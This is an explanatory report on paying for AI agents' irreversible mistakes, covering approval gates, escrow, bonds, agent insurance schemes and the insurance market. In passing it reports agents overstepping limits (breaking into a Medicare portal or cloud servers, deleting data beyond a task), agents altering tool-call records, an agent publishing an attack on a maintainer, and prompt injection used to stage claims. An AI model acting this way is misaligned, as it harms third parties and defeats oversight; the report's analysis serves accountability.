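Written guidelines, like the safety rules in PocketOS's configuration, can't block an action. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added its rules on scope and side effects in September 2025. Nine months later, one of its internal agents broke into the Medicare portal. IMDA recommends enforcing higher-risk limits outside the model where possible, for example by giving an agent read-only access instead of telling it not to write.

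### Harm from small steps

A gate that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose a company lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The agent misreads the refund policy and pays $40 to each of 1,000 customers, for a total of $40,000. Most of them have spent the money before anyone notices.

The company makes the same mistake if it applies the permission rule to each refund separately. With a 2% chance of error and a $1 cost of delay, the expected harm is $0.80 and the expected cost of stopping is $0.98, so under the rule the agent should proceed. But all 1,000 refunds depend on the same reading of the policy, so they will be either all right or all wrong. The expected harm of the whole batch is $800, and an employee could check the agent's reading for much less.

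A limit on the running total would also help. If the agent had needed approval after paying out $2,000 in a day, it would have stopped after 50 refunds. The limit has to cover all the company's agents combined, or ten agents could each spend $2,000 on the same mistake.

Other kinds of harm are harder to add up. An agent that deletes surplus backups takes a reversible step each time until it deletes the last copy. A gate that checks only the command will treat the last deletion like the others, so the gate must also check whether another copy exists. Disclosures can also cause harm in combination. If an agent tells one supplier a new product's launch date and another what the product is made of, a competitor who talks to both may work out the company's plans.

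Sometimes the mistake comes long before the irreversible step. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. A manager who sees only the final order has no reason to question it, so the approval request should also show the inventory figure and where it came from. Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions can't capture this kind of harm, because Claude classified each tool call separately.

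### When waiting causes the harm

Waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. Some agents in Anthropic's sample responded to fire emergencies, although the researchers could not tell which of the actions were real. An agent that waits for approval before raising a fire alarm may do more damage than one that occasionally raises a false alarm.

The permission rule allows for cases where delay can cost more than a mistake. Suppose a security agent sees what looks like a thief copying customer records and wants to suspend the account. There is a 20% chance that the account belongs to an employee working late, in which case suspending it would cost $1,000 in lost work. If the theft is real, waiting half an hour for a person to decide would allow $50,000 of harm. The expected cost of acting is $200 and the expected cost of waiting is $40,000, so the agent should act at once. It should suspend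 the account instead of deleting it, so that the employee can get it back if the agent is wrong.

IMDA recommends that software refuse an action by default if the approval system fails or the supervisor is unreachable. This is sensible for deletions and payments, but it would let the thief keep copying. OpenAI similarly tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Doing nothing is safe only if the situation doesn't get worse in the meantime, so companies need to choose a default for each type of action.

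An agent can also skip a gate that it should respect because it wants to avoid a delay. In the hypothetical case from the Singapore lawyers' report on liability, Alice's assistant broke into a cloud company's servers because she was asleep and might have lost a place in a class if it had waited for her approval. The harm the break-in could do to the company and its customers was far greater than the loss of that place. The assistant also had no right to risk that harm, because Alice could not have authorised a break-in even if she had been awake.

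Waiting periods can conflict with a legal duty to delete. Under EU law, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, usually within a month. A two-week wait fits within that limit, but thieves could steal the data in the meantime. The company can reduce this risk by locking the data so that only a few people can restore it.

A badly placed approval gate can cause a loss. Suppose a travel agent program cancels a customer's hotel room and then asks for approval to book a better one. If the customer takes three hours to answer, both rooms may be gone. The program should ask before it cancels the first room, so that the customer still has a room while deciding.

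## Escrow, bonds and collateral

Some mistakes get past every approval gate. The provider may then be unable to pay for them, or may owe very little because of a liability cap. Setting money aside before the agent starts work helps with both problems. The victim can collect from that money, and the provider has something to lose even if it owns little else.

In an escrow, a third party holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A bond is a sum that someone forfeits for breaking a promise, like the bond that protects a defendant against a mistaken injunction. Collateral is money or property that someone pledges to cover a possible debt.

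Construction companies have long used performance bonds. A surety, usually an insurer, promises to pay the customer up to a fixed amount if the builder fails to finish the job. The surety can normally claim that money back from the builder, so the builder still has a reason to finish.

A surety can also make a judgment-proof firm more careful. In the earlier example, a firm with $100,000 skipped a $30,000 precaution that would have cut the chance of $1,000,000 in harm from 10% to 2%. If the law required a $1,000,000 bond, the firm couldn't deposit that much and would have to find a surety. If the surety could recover $100,000 from the firm after an accident, the surety's expected loss would be $90,000 without the precaution and $18,000 with it. The firm's $30,000 precaution would save the surety an expected $72,000, so the surety would probably insist on it before signing.

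### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that people hire for single jobs. Its Agentic Risk Standard sets out who holds the money at each step and what must happen before anyone releases it. The requestor is the user, or an assistant agent acting for the user. The business agent does the job, and an evaluator decides whether it did so properly. For riskier jobs, an underwriter charges a premium and agrees to cover a possible loss.

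A job goes through a request, a negotiation, a transaction and an evaluation before it closes. Both sides sign the final terms, including the price, the deadline and the test for success. Software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word of the terms. Every later step must include the hash, so neither side can switch to a different version.

Escrow is enough if the user can lose only the fee. Suppose an agent charges $50 to make a slide deck. The user puts $50 in escrow, and the evaluator decides whether to release it to the provider or return it to the user. But the fee is a poor guide to the risk if the agent can also reach the user's files. A coding agent that charges $20 can delete a database worth far more, and refunding the $20 would cover little of the loss. Hua, Peng and colleagues limit their design to money and leave other assets to future work.

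Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the user's own money to do the job, because that money is gone before anyone can check the result. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider asks for a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. An underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a $0.20 premium, provided that the business agent posts $1 as collateral. If the underwriter covers the full $10, the possible results are as follows:

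| | The exchange succeeds | The agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Gets his Canadian dollars and pays $2.20 | Gets $10 and his fee back, and pays $0.20 |
| Provider | Earns $2 and gets its collateral back | Earns nothing and loses $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Pays $9 and keeps the $0.20 |

At these prices the underwriter breaks even if the agent fails about one job in 45. The collateral would not deter a thief, who could keep the $10 and lose only the $1 and the $2 fee, so the underwriter has to know whom it is dealing with.

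If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. An assistant agent acting for Andy can release the $10 only if Andy or the underwriter also approves. An underwriter with $9 at stake may look more closely than a user who has already clicked through fifty prompts.

#### The simulation

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the user had to hand over money first. The median amount was about $55, and the chance of losing it averaged 15%. The underwriter asked for more collateral when the risk looked higher, and set its premium by this formula:

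premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + markup)

For a $100 job with a 15% risk and $40 of collateral, the premium is $9 without a markup and $14.40 with a 60% markup.

With no markup, users chose cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than without an underwriter. But the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. At a markup of 100%, users chose cover for only 13% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower. The underwriter did best at a markup of 60%, which left it with $9,431. Collateral also prevented 12% to 23% of failures, because some risky jobs never went ahead.

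The loss figures count only the money agents lost and leave out premiums, so users gained less than the percentages suggest. The researchers also chose the failure rates and participants' behaviour without trying to match a real market.

The most worrying result came from an underwriter that missed every risky provider. Its premiums were so low that 82% of users bought cover. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the simulation, but the underwriter ended up $67,483 in debt because it kept paying claims after its money ran out. A real underwriter would stop paying, and users would again have claims against a company that couldn't pay. The standard includes an optional vault for the underwriter's reserves.

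### Escrow in agent payments

Much of the support for these schemes comes from people who work on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that courts are useless against agents, because nobody can sue an agent or make it testify. It proposes replacing courts with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. But a victim can usually sue the person or company that runs the agent, so the argument is more convincing when the operator is anonymous or the dispute is too small to be worth a lawsuit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could also forfeit computing time for breaking a contract, but leaves the design to future work.

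Some supporters have a business interest. People from t54.ai, which hosts the Agentic Risk Standard's code, and from Virtuals, which runs a system for deals between agents, helped write the standard. Virtuals also developed a simpler escrow with an AI team at the Ethereum Foundation, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Ethereum's ERC-8183 Could Unlock Secure Payments for AI Agents*. In this escrow, described in *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the client deposits a fee, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the fee or refunds it. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, the client can take the money back. Neither side can appeal. The proposal was still a draft in November 2026.

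This draft shows why escrowing the fee is not enough. One of its examples is an agent that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. The provider receives the client's money at the start, but if the provider does nothing, the refund after the deadline covers only the service fee.

These arrangements also depend on an honest evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it. Among other solutions, it proposes making evaluators post their own bonds.

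The more general payment systems offered less protection in 2026. With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price and the agent sends back a signed payment (Agentic AI Foundation, *402 Payment Required*, 2026). In May, x402's maintainers accepted an option for refundable payments, proposed in *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026). The option builds on a payment system from the blockchain Base that lets a buyer reclaim whatever the seller has not collected by a deadline (Base, *Capture an Authorization*). But x402's *Payment Schemes* still listed only three other options in June, and Coinbase's developer kit supported the same three in August. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, x402's basic rules also don't set an order for payments and refunds. An auditor therefore can't tell from the receipts whether a refund followed a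 real payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent mainly prove what the user authorised. With AP2, for example, a user can sign either a particular shopping cart or a general request with limits. *SoK* says AP2 supports escrow, but Hua, Peng and colleagues, who examine the protocol in more detail, say it defines no escrow, collateral, reimbursement or dispute process.

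Proof of authority can also be incomplete. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, but it would not expressly require the companies' records to be linked.

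### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an escrow that settles claims using a record of the agent's tool calls (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026). The provider deposits its own money and forfeits some of it when its agent breaks a promise. Although the title calls this insurance, the scheme doesn't pool risks or charge a premium.

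The provider first registers the promise in a smart contract. In the researchers' example, the provider promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The promise comes with a fixed payout of 0.1 ether, a reserve of 1 ether, and a check, which is a small program that uses the record of a session to determine whether the assistant complied. The provider can add to the reserve but can't change the rule or the payout without registering a new promise.

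A reserve of 1 ether covers ten claims of 0.1 ether each. If a faulty update makes the assistant email strangers in 25 users' sessions, the first ten users to file get paid, and the other 15 have to wait for the provider to add money. Each session also allows only one payout per promise, so a user whose assistant emailed 500 strangers gets the same amount as one whose assistant emailed one.

#### Records that reveal tampering

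While the agent works, the surrounding software records each tool call, its result and any approval the user gave. After every entry, it computes a hash of the record so far, signs the hash and sends it to the user. If anyone later changes or removes an entry, the record no longer matches the user's hash. The software also sends a signed notice before each tool call and waits until the user's program has stored it, so the provider can't run a call and leave it out of the record. The provider keeps the full record because it may contain private data, but the software regularly publishes hashes on the blockchain for users who haven't kept their own.

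Agents themselves may tamper with records. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The insurance scheme assumes that the agent can't change the recording software and that the provider has installed it correctly, so a dishonest provider could still defeat the scheme by installing the software incorrectly.

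A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and deposits a bond. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and runs the check. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the 0.1 ether and the bond back. If it didn't, the provider gets the bond. If the record is missing, late or altered, the user wins automatically. The EU's product liability directive treats companies that withhold evidence similarly.

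All this recording adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and costs under one cent per session in blockchain fees.

#### Missed violations and false alarms

The researchers tried the checks on three existing tests of agents, first using the records the agents' software normally keeps. For two of the tests, they then changed the software to record permissions and other important details as separate data.

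| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected in ordinary records | Detected in structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not repeated |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The overall detection rates are high mainly because of AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. A program can easily spot a payment to an account that isn't on a list. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and must follow rules such as getting a customer's confirmation before making changes. A simple program can't reliably recognize that confirmation when the customer types "yes, go ahead" in the middle of a conversation. Detection more than tripled when the agent had to ask for confirmation through a separate tool that saved the answer.

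The checks also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, and in 7.4% with structured records. In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message, but the check flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list. If the 7.4% rate applied to 1,000 harmless sessions and every eligible user claimed, the provider would owe 7.4 ether, more than seven times its reserve.

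Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. Language models labeled which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained violations, and human reviewers agreed with 51 of the 60 labels they checked.

### Payouts for irreversible harm

Neither design restores what an agent has destroyed or undoes a disclosure. The Agentic Risk Standard works best for irreversible payments, because an underwriter can replace $10 with another $10. It has no agreed way to value a deleted archive or a leaked medical file.

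A fixed payout, like a sum agreed in a contract, avoids the valuation problem but may be far from the actual loss. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues examine real incidents, including one in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent cryptocurrency that its operator valued at about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The payment would have breached a promised spending limit, but a payout of 0.1 ether would be $300 if ether were worth $3,000.

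Raising the payout would make staged claims more attractive. A user could hide an instruction in a document, get the assistant to email the user's own second account, and collect the payout without having lost anything. The researchers accept such claims because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it. The payout works like a reward for finding a security flaw. Still, ten such claims would empty the reserve before anyone with a real loss could file. A provider that found a reliable trick could also use it in its own sessions to take back its deposit. Users would be able to see on the blockchain that the reserve was empty, but they might see it too late.

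Many harmful actions also don't break a rule that a program can check. One agent published an article attacking a volunteer maintainer after he rejected its code. The record could include the article, but no simple check can determine whether it was defamatory. General-purpose tools cause a different problem. When an agent runs a command, a check can confirm that the user approved it, but can't determine which files the command deleted.

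The scheme also leaves out most third parties, because only the user registered for a session can claim. If an assistant emails a patient's file to a stranger, the clinic that uses the assistant could collect the payout while the patient gets nothing. The clinic must also file within 30 days of the session's end, but in the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning came almost twelve weeks after the breach.

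A third design is meant to match the payout to the loss. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) requires the provider to name a method of repair before the agent acts. If the agent deletes too many rows from a database, for example, the software first restores a snapshot. A formula then sets the payout from the number of rows still missing and the length of the outage, up to a cap. Restitution comes before compensation, as in the International Law Commission's rules for states. The design excludes leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects because nobody can reliably repair them or put a limit on the loss beforehand. The paper proposes requiring approval for those actions instead.

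In a simulated database, the blockchain scheme cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with only checking permissions and attempting repairs. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout formula did exactly as well. The blockchain scheme's advantage is that a provider can't block a payout by refusing to cooperate, which matters most when the provider would otherwise control the escrow.

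### Locked capital

Money in a bond can't pay salaries or buy equipment, and most of it may never be needed. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, a bond equal to one maximum payout protected users as well as larger bonds did when failures happened separately. On average, only 3% of the largest bond they tried was in use. But when many failures happened together, a bond of ten maximum payouts covered bursts of eight failures and fell short at 16.

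Agents are likely to fail together, since thousands of customers may be using the same model and receive the same faulty update. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, each of whom could lose a database worth $39,000. A bond covering all of them would be $390 million. A bond covering 100 losses at a time would require the provider to lock up $3.9 million. Financing that at 8% would cost $312,000 a year, or about $31 per customer. A customer paying $20 a month might accept the resulting 13% price rise. But if a faulty update destroyed 500 databases in one day, the bond would cover only a fifth of the losses.

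## Insurance for agent errors

A bond locks up one provider's money against that provider's mistakes. An insurer instead collects a smaller sum, the premium, from many companies and pays the few that have a loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 in a year. About ten will, for a total of $10 million, or $10,000 per company. If every company pays a predictable $14,000 premium to avoid the small risk of a ruinous loss, the insurer can cover the ten losses and has $4 million left for its costs, its profit and the years with more than ten.

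### A premium for an agent

The same arithmetic applies to smaller, more frequent mistakes. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated. Suppose also that one in 2,000 of those irreversible actions goes wrong, and that each error costs $5,000.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% of 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
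| Mistakes | 8,000 ÷ 2,000 | 4 |
| Expected loss | 4 × $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Loading | 40% of $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Premium | $20,000 + $8,000 | $28,000 |

The insurer adds the loading to cover expenses, profit and reserves. In return, the company is protected against a bad year. The company has about a 5% chance of eight or more mistakes in a year, twice the average. An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects 4,000 mistakes a year, and if they happen independently, the total will be within about 3% of that in 19 years out of 20.

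Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a similar formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. It multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many losses at once. They would measure use by the agent's activity instead of the customer's revenue, which is a poor indicator of how much an agent does. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in this market.

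### What makes a risk insurable

To insure a risk, an insurer has to be able to measure it. Its customers' losses also have to be mostly independent of each other, and being insured must not make losses much more common. Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published a fuller list of nine criteria in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the list to generative AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that generative AI failed three of the criteria: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much more the customer knows about the risk than the insurer does. It clearly met only one, and the other five were doubtful.

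On the average loss, Allen cites cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. That comparison overstates the problem for agents, because insurers don't have to cover refunds and copyright in the same policy. Losses from deleted databases probably vary much less.

The error rate is harder to estimate. To be fairly sure that an agent makes a mistake in no more than one in 2,000 irreversible actions, the company would need to observe about 6,000 of them without a mistake. At 8,000 actions a year, that would take nine months, and by then the company may be using a new model. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $40,000, and an insurer charging $28,000 loses money on the average policy.

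Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely less on past claims and more on tests of the current system. Insurers would use realistic trial tasks to see how often the agent fails and deliberate attacks to see how badly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating losses from records of what an agent did and where the customer uses it. Either method can miss a failure that depends on something the tests or records don't cover, such as a forgotten token in an unrelated file.

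Insurance can also make customers careless, so insurers usually make them bear part of each loss. With a deductible of $1,000 per mistake, the company in the example would pay $4,000 of its expected loss itself, and its premium would fall to $22,400.

An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones before selling them policies also has to charge them all the same price, say $28,000 a year. A company that expects one $5,000 mistake a year will decline, while one that expects ten such mistakes will be glad to pay. The insurer then has to raise its price, which drives away more of the careful companies.

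### One faulty update

Suppose 400 of the insurer's 1,000 customers run their agents on the same model. A faulty update makes the model get one in 20 irreversible actions wrong, and the developer takes two weeks to fix it. In that time, each of the 400 companies' agents make about 15 mistakes, which cost the company about $77,000 in total, so the insurer owes the 400 companies roughly $31 million. It also has to pay about $20 million for all its customers' ordinary mistakes, but it collected only $28 million in premiums for the whole year.

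Selling more policies would not help. An insurer twice as large, with the same mix of customers, would collect twice the premiums and owe twice as much after the update.

If the insurer knew that such an update would happen once in 20 years, it could add about $1,500 to each premium and arrange the missing $23 million in advance. If it happened every other year, the insurer would have to add about $15,000. Nobody has enough data to say which figure is closer to correct.

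Faulty model updates have already affected all of a model's users at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change within about a week because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use, and that most developers keep a second supplier ready. A second supplier helps when a model stops working, but a developer has no reason to switch if the model seems to be working while it deletes the wrong records.

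So far, insurers have protected themselves mainly with low limits and exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain losses from the cover. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, at least for now. That would keep the insurer solvent after the faulty update, but it would leave the 400 customers without compensation for those two weeks.

Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply when an accident has several causes. The PocketOS deletion involved a model that went beyond its task, a token that gave access to the whole account, and a hosting service that deleted data without asking for confirmation. An insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, while the customer could blame the token. Trout and colleagues concede that without detailed logs, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from writing the contract to settling the claim.

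### The market in late 2026

Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for harms such as injury, property damage and defamation. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one of these exclusions, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, and this definition covers practically every current agent.

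More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a claim could lose cover merely because the claimant alleges that AI was involved. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

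These exclusions matter less for deleted databases than for injuries and defamation. Standard American general liability policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they seldom covered lost data even before the exclusions. A company that loses data would claim on its cyber policy or, if it supplies software, its professional liability policy. Many of those policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank's warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims.

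Other insurers have started to sell explicit cover for AI. On 10 November 2026 Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for AI agents, aimed at small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous tool calls and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*). The highest limits for dedicated AI policies are between $25 million and $50 million per customer. That would be more than enough for one small company's database, but Trout and colleagues say the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much.

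*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions with 55 threats from AI. It finds that insurers are specialising, with some emphasising errors in a model's output, for example, and others deepfake fraud. The comparison rests on insurers' public statements, and a contract may not cover a particular agent failure even if the insurer's brochure mentions such failures. No insurer seems to have announced paying a claim under a policy written for agent errors, though some may have paid, since insurers usually keep claims confidential. It is therefore not yet clear how these contracts work in practice.

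A buyer also has to choose the right kind of policy. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes to others. In the earlier example, a contract capped the provider's liability at $240 for a $39,000 database loss, so the provider's insurer would owe no more than $240. To recover the rest, the customer would need first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses.

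How an insurance policy defines one loss can matter just as much. The agent that misread a refund policy, for example, paid $40 to each of 1,000 customers. If the company's insurance has a $1,000 deductible per loss and treats each refund as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If it treats the misreading as a single loss, the insurer pays $39,000. Trout and colleagues recommend defining a single loss in the contract, since courts have traditionally grouped losses by time and place, a method poorly suited to software.

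### AIUC-1 and conditions for cover

Some insurers use technical standards to decide which agents they will cover. One is AIUC-1, which AIUC published in 2025 for companies that build or use agents. To be certified, a company must reach minimum scores in quarterly tests, and AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The older international standard ISO 42001 requires companies to test their systems but sets no minimum scores. AIUC-1 doesn't cover the companies that supply the underlying models, so it offers little protection against a faulty model update.

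In August 2026 Lovable, whose agent builds software from written descriptions, became the first coding agent platform with this certificate. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the certificate comes with cover from Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

Trout and colleagues list what an insurer should ask before covering an agent. Several of the questions bear on irreversible actions:

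- Does the agent carry out actions or only recommend them?
- What can its credentials open?
- Can the company show that it is able to roll back changes?
- How often do human reviewers overrule the agent?

Once the policy is in force, the insurer would, under the proposal, track how often the agent moves money, runs code or writes to outside systems, and whether approval gates stop it when they should.

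These are recommendations, and few insurers publish what they require. Allen mentions that Beazley, a large insurer, requires answers to questions about AI management as a condition of cover. Insurers of agent errors may follow the example of cyber insurers, which give discounts of up to 25% for good security, including reliable backups.

The question about overruling is useful because reviewers may approve nearly everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An insurer that gave a discount for any human approval would reward companies whose reviewers do this.

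Nothing on the list directly measures how many of an agent's actions are irreversible. The number of writes to outside systems is a poor substitute because many writes are easy to undo. If insurers counted irreversible actions, the company in the example could halve its $28,000 premium by having its agent archive half of the records it now deletes.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that sets conditions and prices does part of a regulator's job. Fire insurers founded a laboratory in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and American building codes later came to rely on its certificates. In the mid-1980s, after premiums rose, American malpractice insurers began sharing their claims with the anaesthetists' professional society to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about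 one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The insurers were not the only cause, because better monitoring equipment also spread in those years.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should cover companies that adopt AI safeguards instead of excluding AI altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that even refusing to insure AI helps, because it gives AI companies a reason to develop clearer safety standards.

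The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often compete by charging too little, and may teach customers to complete checklists or hide evidence instead of preventing accidents. Ransomware insurance may also have encouraged attacks, since criminals knew that somebody could pay. In response, Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years for insured companies and by 250% across the economy, though companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

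Allen also questions insurers' legitimacy, since nobody elected them and they don't have to consider any public interest beyond their own losses. He accepts this for cybersecurity, where Congress was too slow to set detailed rules. But he complains that most insurers are withdrawing from AI, and a company gains nothing by improving its agent if the insurer will refuse cover anyway.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers can add little protection where customers already punish bad products. A coding agent that keeps deleting its users' databases will lose those users whether or not anyone is insured. An insurer's conditions for coverage could do more to protect people outside the contract, such as a patient whose file an agent leaks, because they can't take their business elsewhere. That protection is weaker if patients seldom win enough money for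 the insurer to worry about payouts.

### Compulsory cover

Companies with too few assets to pay a judgment have little reason to buy liability insurance, so governments have often made it compulsory. Massachusetts required it for cars in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Compulsory coverage also keeps careful companies in the insurance pool.

If the judgment-proof firm in the earlier example had to insure the full $1,000,000 of harm, the $30,000 precaution would cut its premium before loading from $100,000 to $20,000, so the firm would take it. This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution. Otherwise, the firm pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

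Compulsory cover also lets insurers in effect ban a certain kind of agent by refusing to insure it, even if they refuse only because they lack data. A legislature could reduce this problem by at first requiring cover only for agents that handle other people's money or health records, and only in amounts that insurers already sell.

Trout would require insurance only from the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and only for catastrophes. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would do little good. He would also bar a company from using an insurer it owns, because the risk would stay with the company. He prefers a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers, so that each has a reason to monitor the others. His proposal might prevent a faulty model from reaching thousands of customers, but it would not help people harmed by a two-person start-up that can't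 pay for an ordinary mistake.

### Losses that insurance cannot cover

Insurance can pay for the 300 hours that staff spend rebuilding a database that an agent has destroyed, but it can't bring back the records they never find or make a leaked medical file private again. It can also make recovery more likely. Cyber insurers run hotlines that send specialists to a customer within hours of an attack, and Trout and colleagues want the same for agent errors. A specialist who knew that hosting companies sometimes keep hidden copies might have saved the data of the other Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume.

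Insurers cannot pay for harm larger than their pooled funds. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and to offer almost no cover above $50 billion. They put a pandemic started with the help of AI in the above-$50 billion group.

No developer could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. To make developers pay for the risk of one, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

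Suppose a flaw in a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court would award $1 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected loss. Weil would allow these damages without proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts require today.

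The size of the award depends on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If the chance were one in a million, the right sum would be $100 million instead of $1 billion, and no judge could tell which probability was correct. A regulator has to make the same guess when deciding how much safety to demand, so this objection is not a reason to prefer regulation.

The proposal also conflicts with existing law. If the minor accident caused $5 million of harm, an award of $1 billion would be 200 times the compensation, far above the US Supreme Court's rough limit of ten times. A developer that expected such an award would have a strong reason to hide its minor accidents, which others most need to learn from.

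Some scholars would instead limit or bar punitive damages, so that insurers could predict what they might owe and cover more of it. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, report this disagreement without settling it. Weil's approach fits better where no insurer would offer enough cover even if punitive damages were limited or barred. But a developer that can't pay $1 billion after the catastrophe can't pay it after the minor accident either, so his proposal works only for rich companies or together with compulsory insurance.

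The United States divides the cost of nuclear accidents into layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI. Such a system would compensate victims of a catastrophe, which Weil's awards could not do, but it could make developers less careful if the government charged nothing for its share. There is some evidence that this happened with the government's support for terrorism insurance after 2001.

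## Actions an agent should not be allowed to take

Insurance, bonds and damages assume that somebody can pay for a mistake afterwards. For a few actions, payment isn't good enough, and it is better to prevent agents from ever taking them. But a ban also stops agents from doing useful work, so companies and legislatures need a way to decide which actions to ban. The legal article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) offers a place to start.

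### Consent, payment and prohibition

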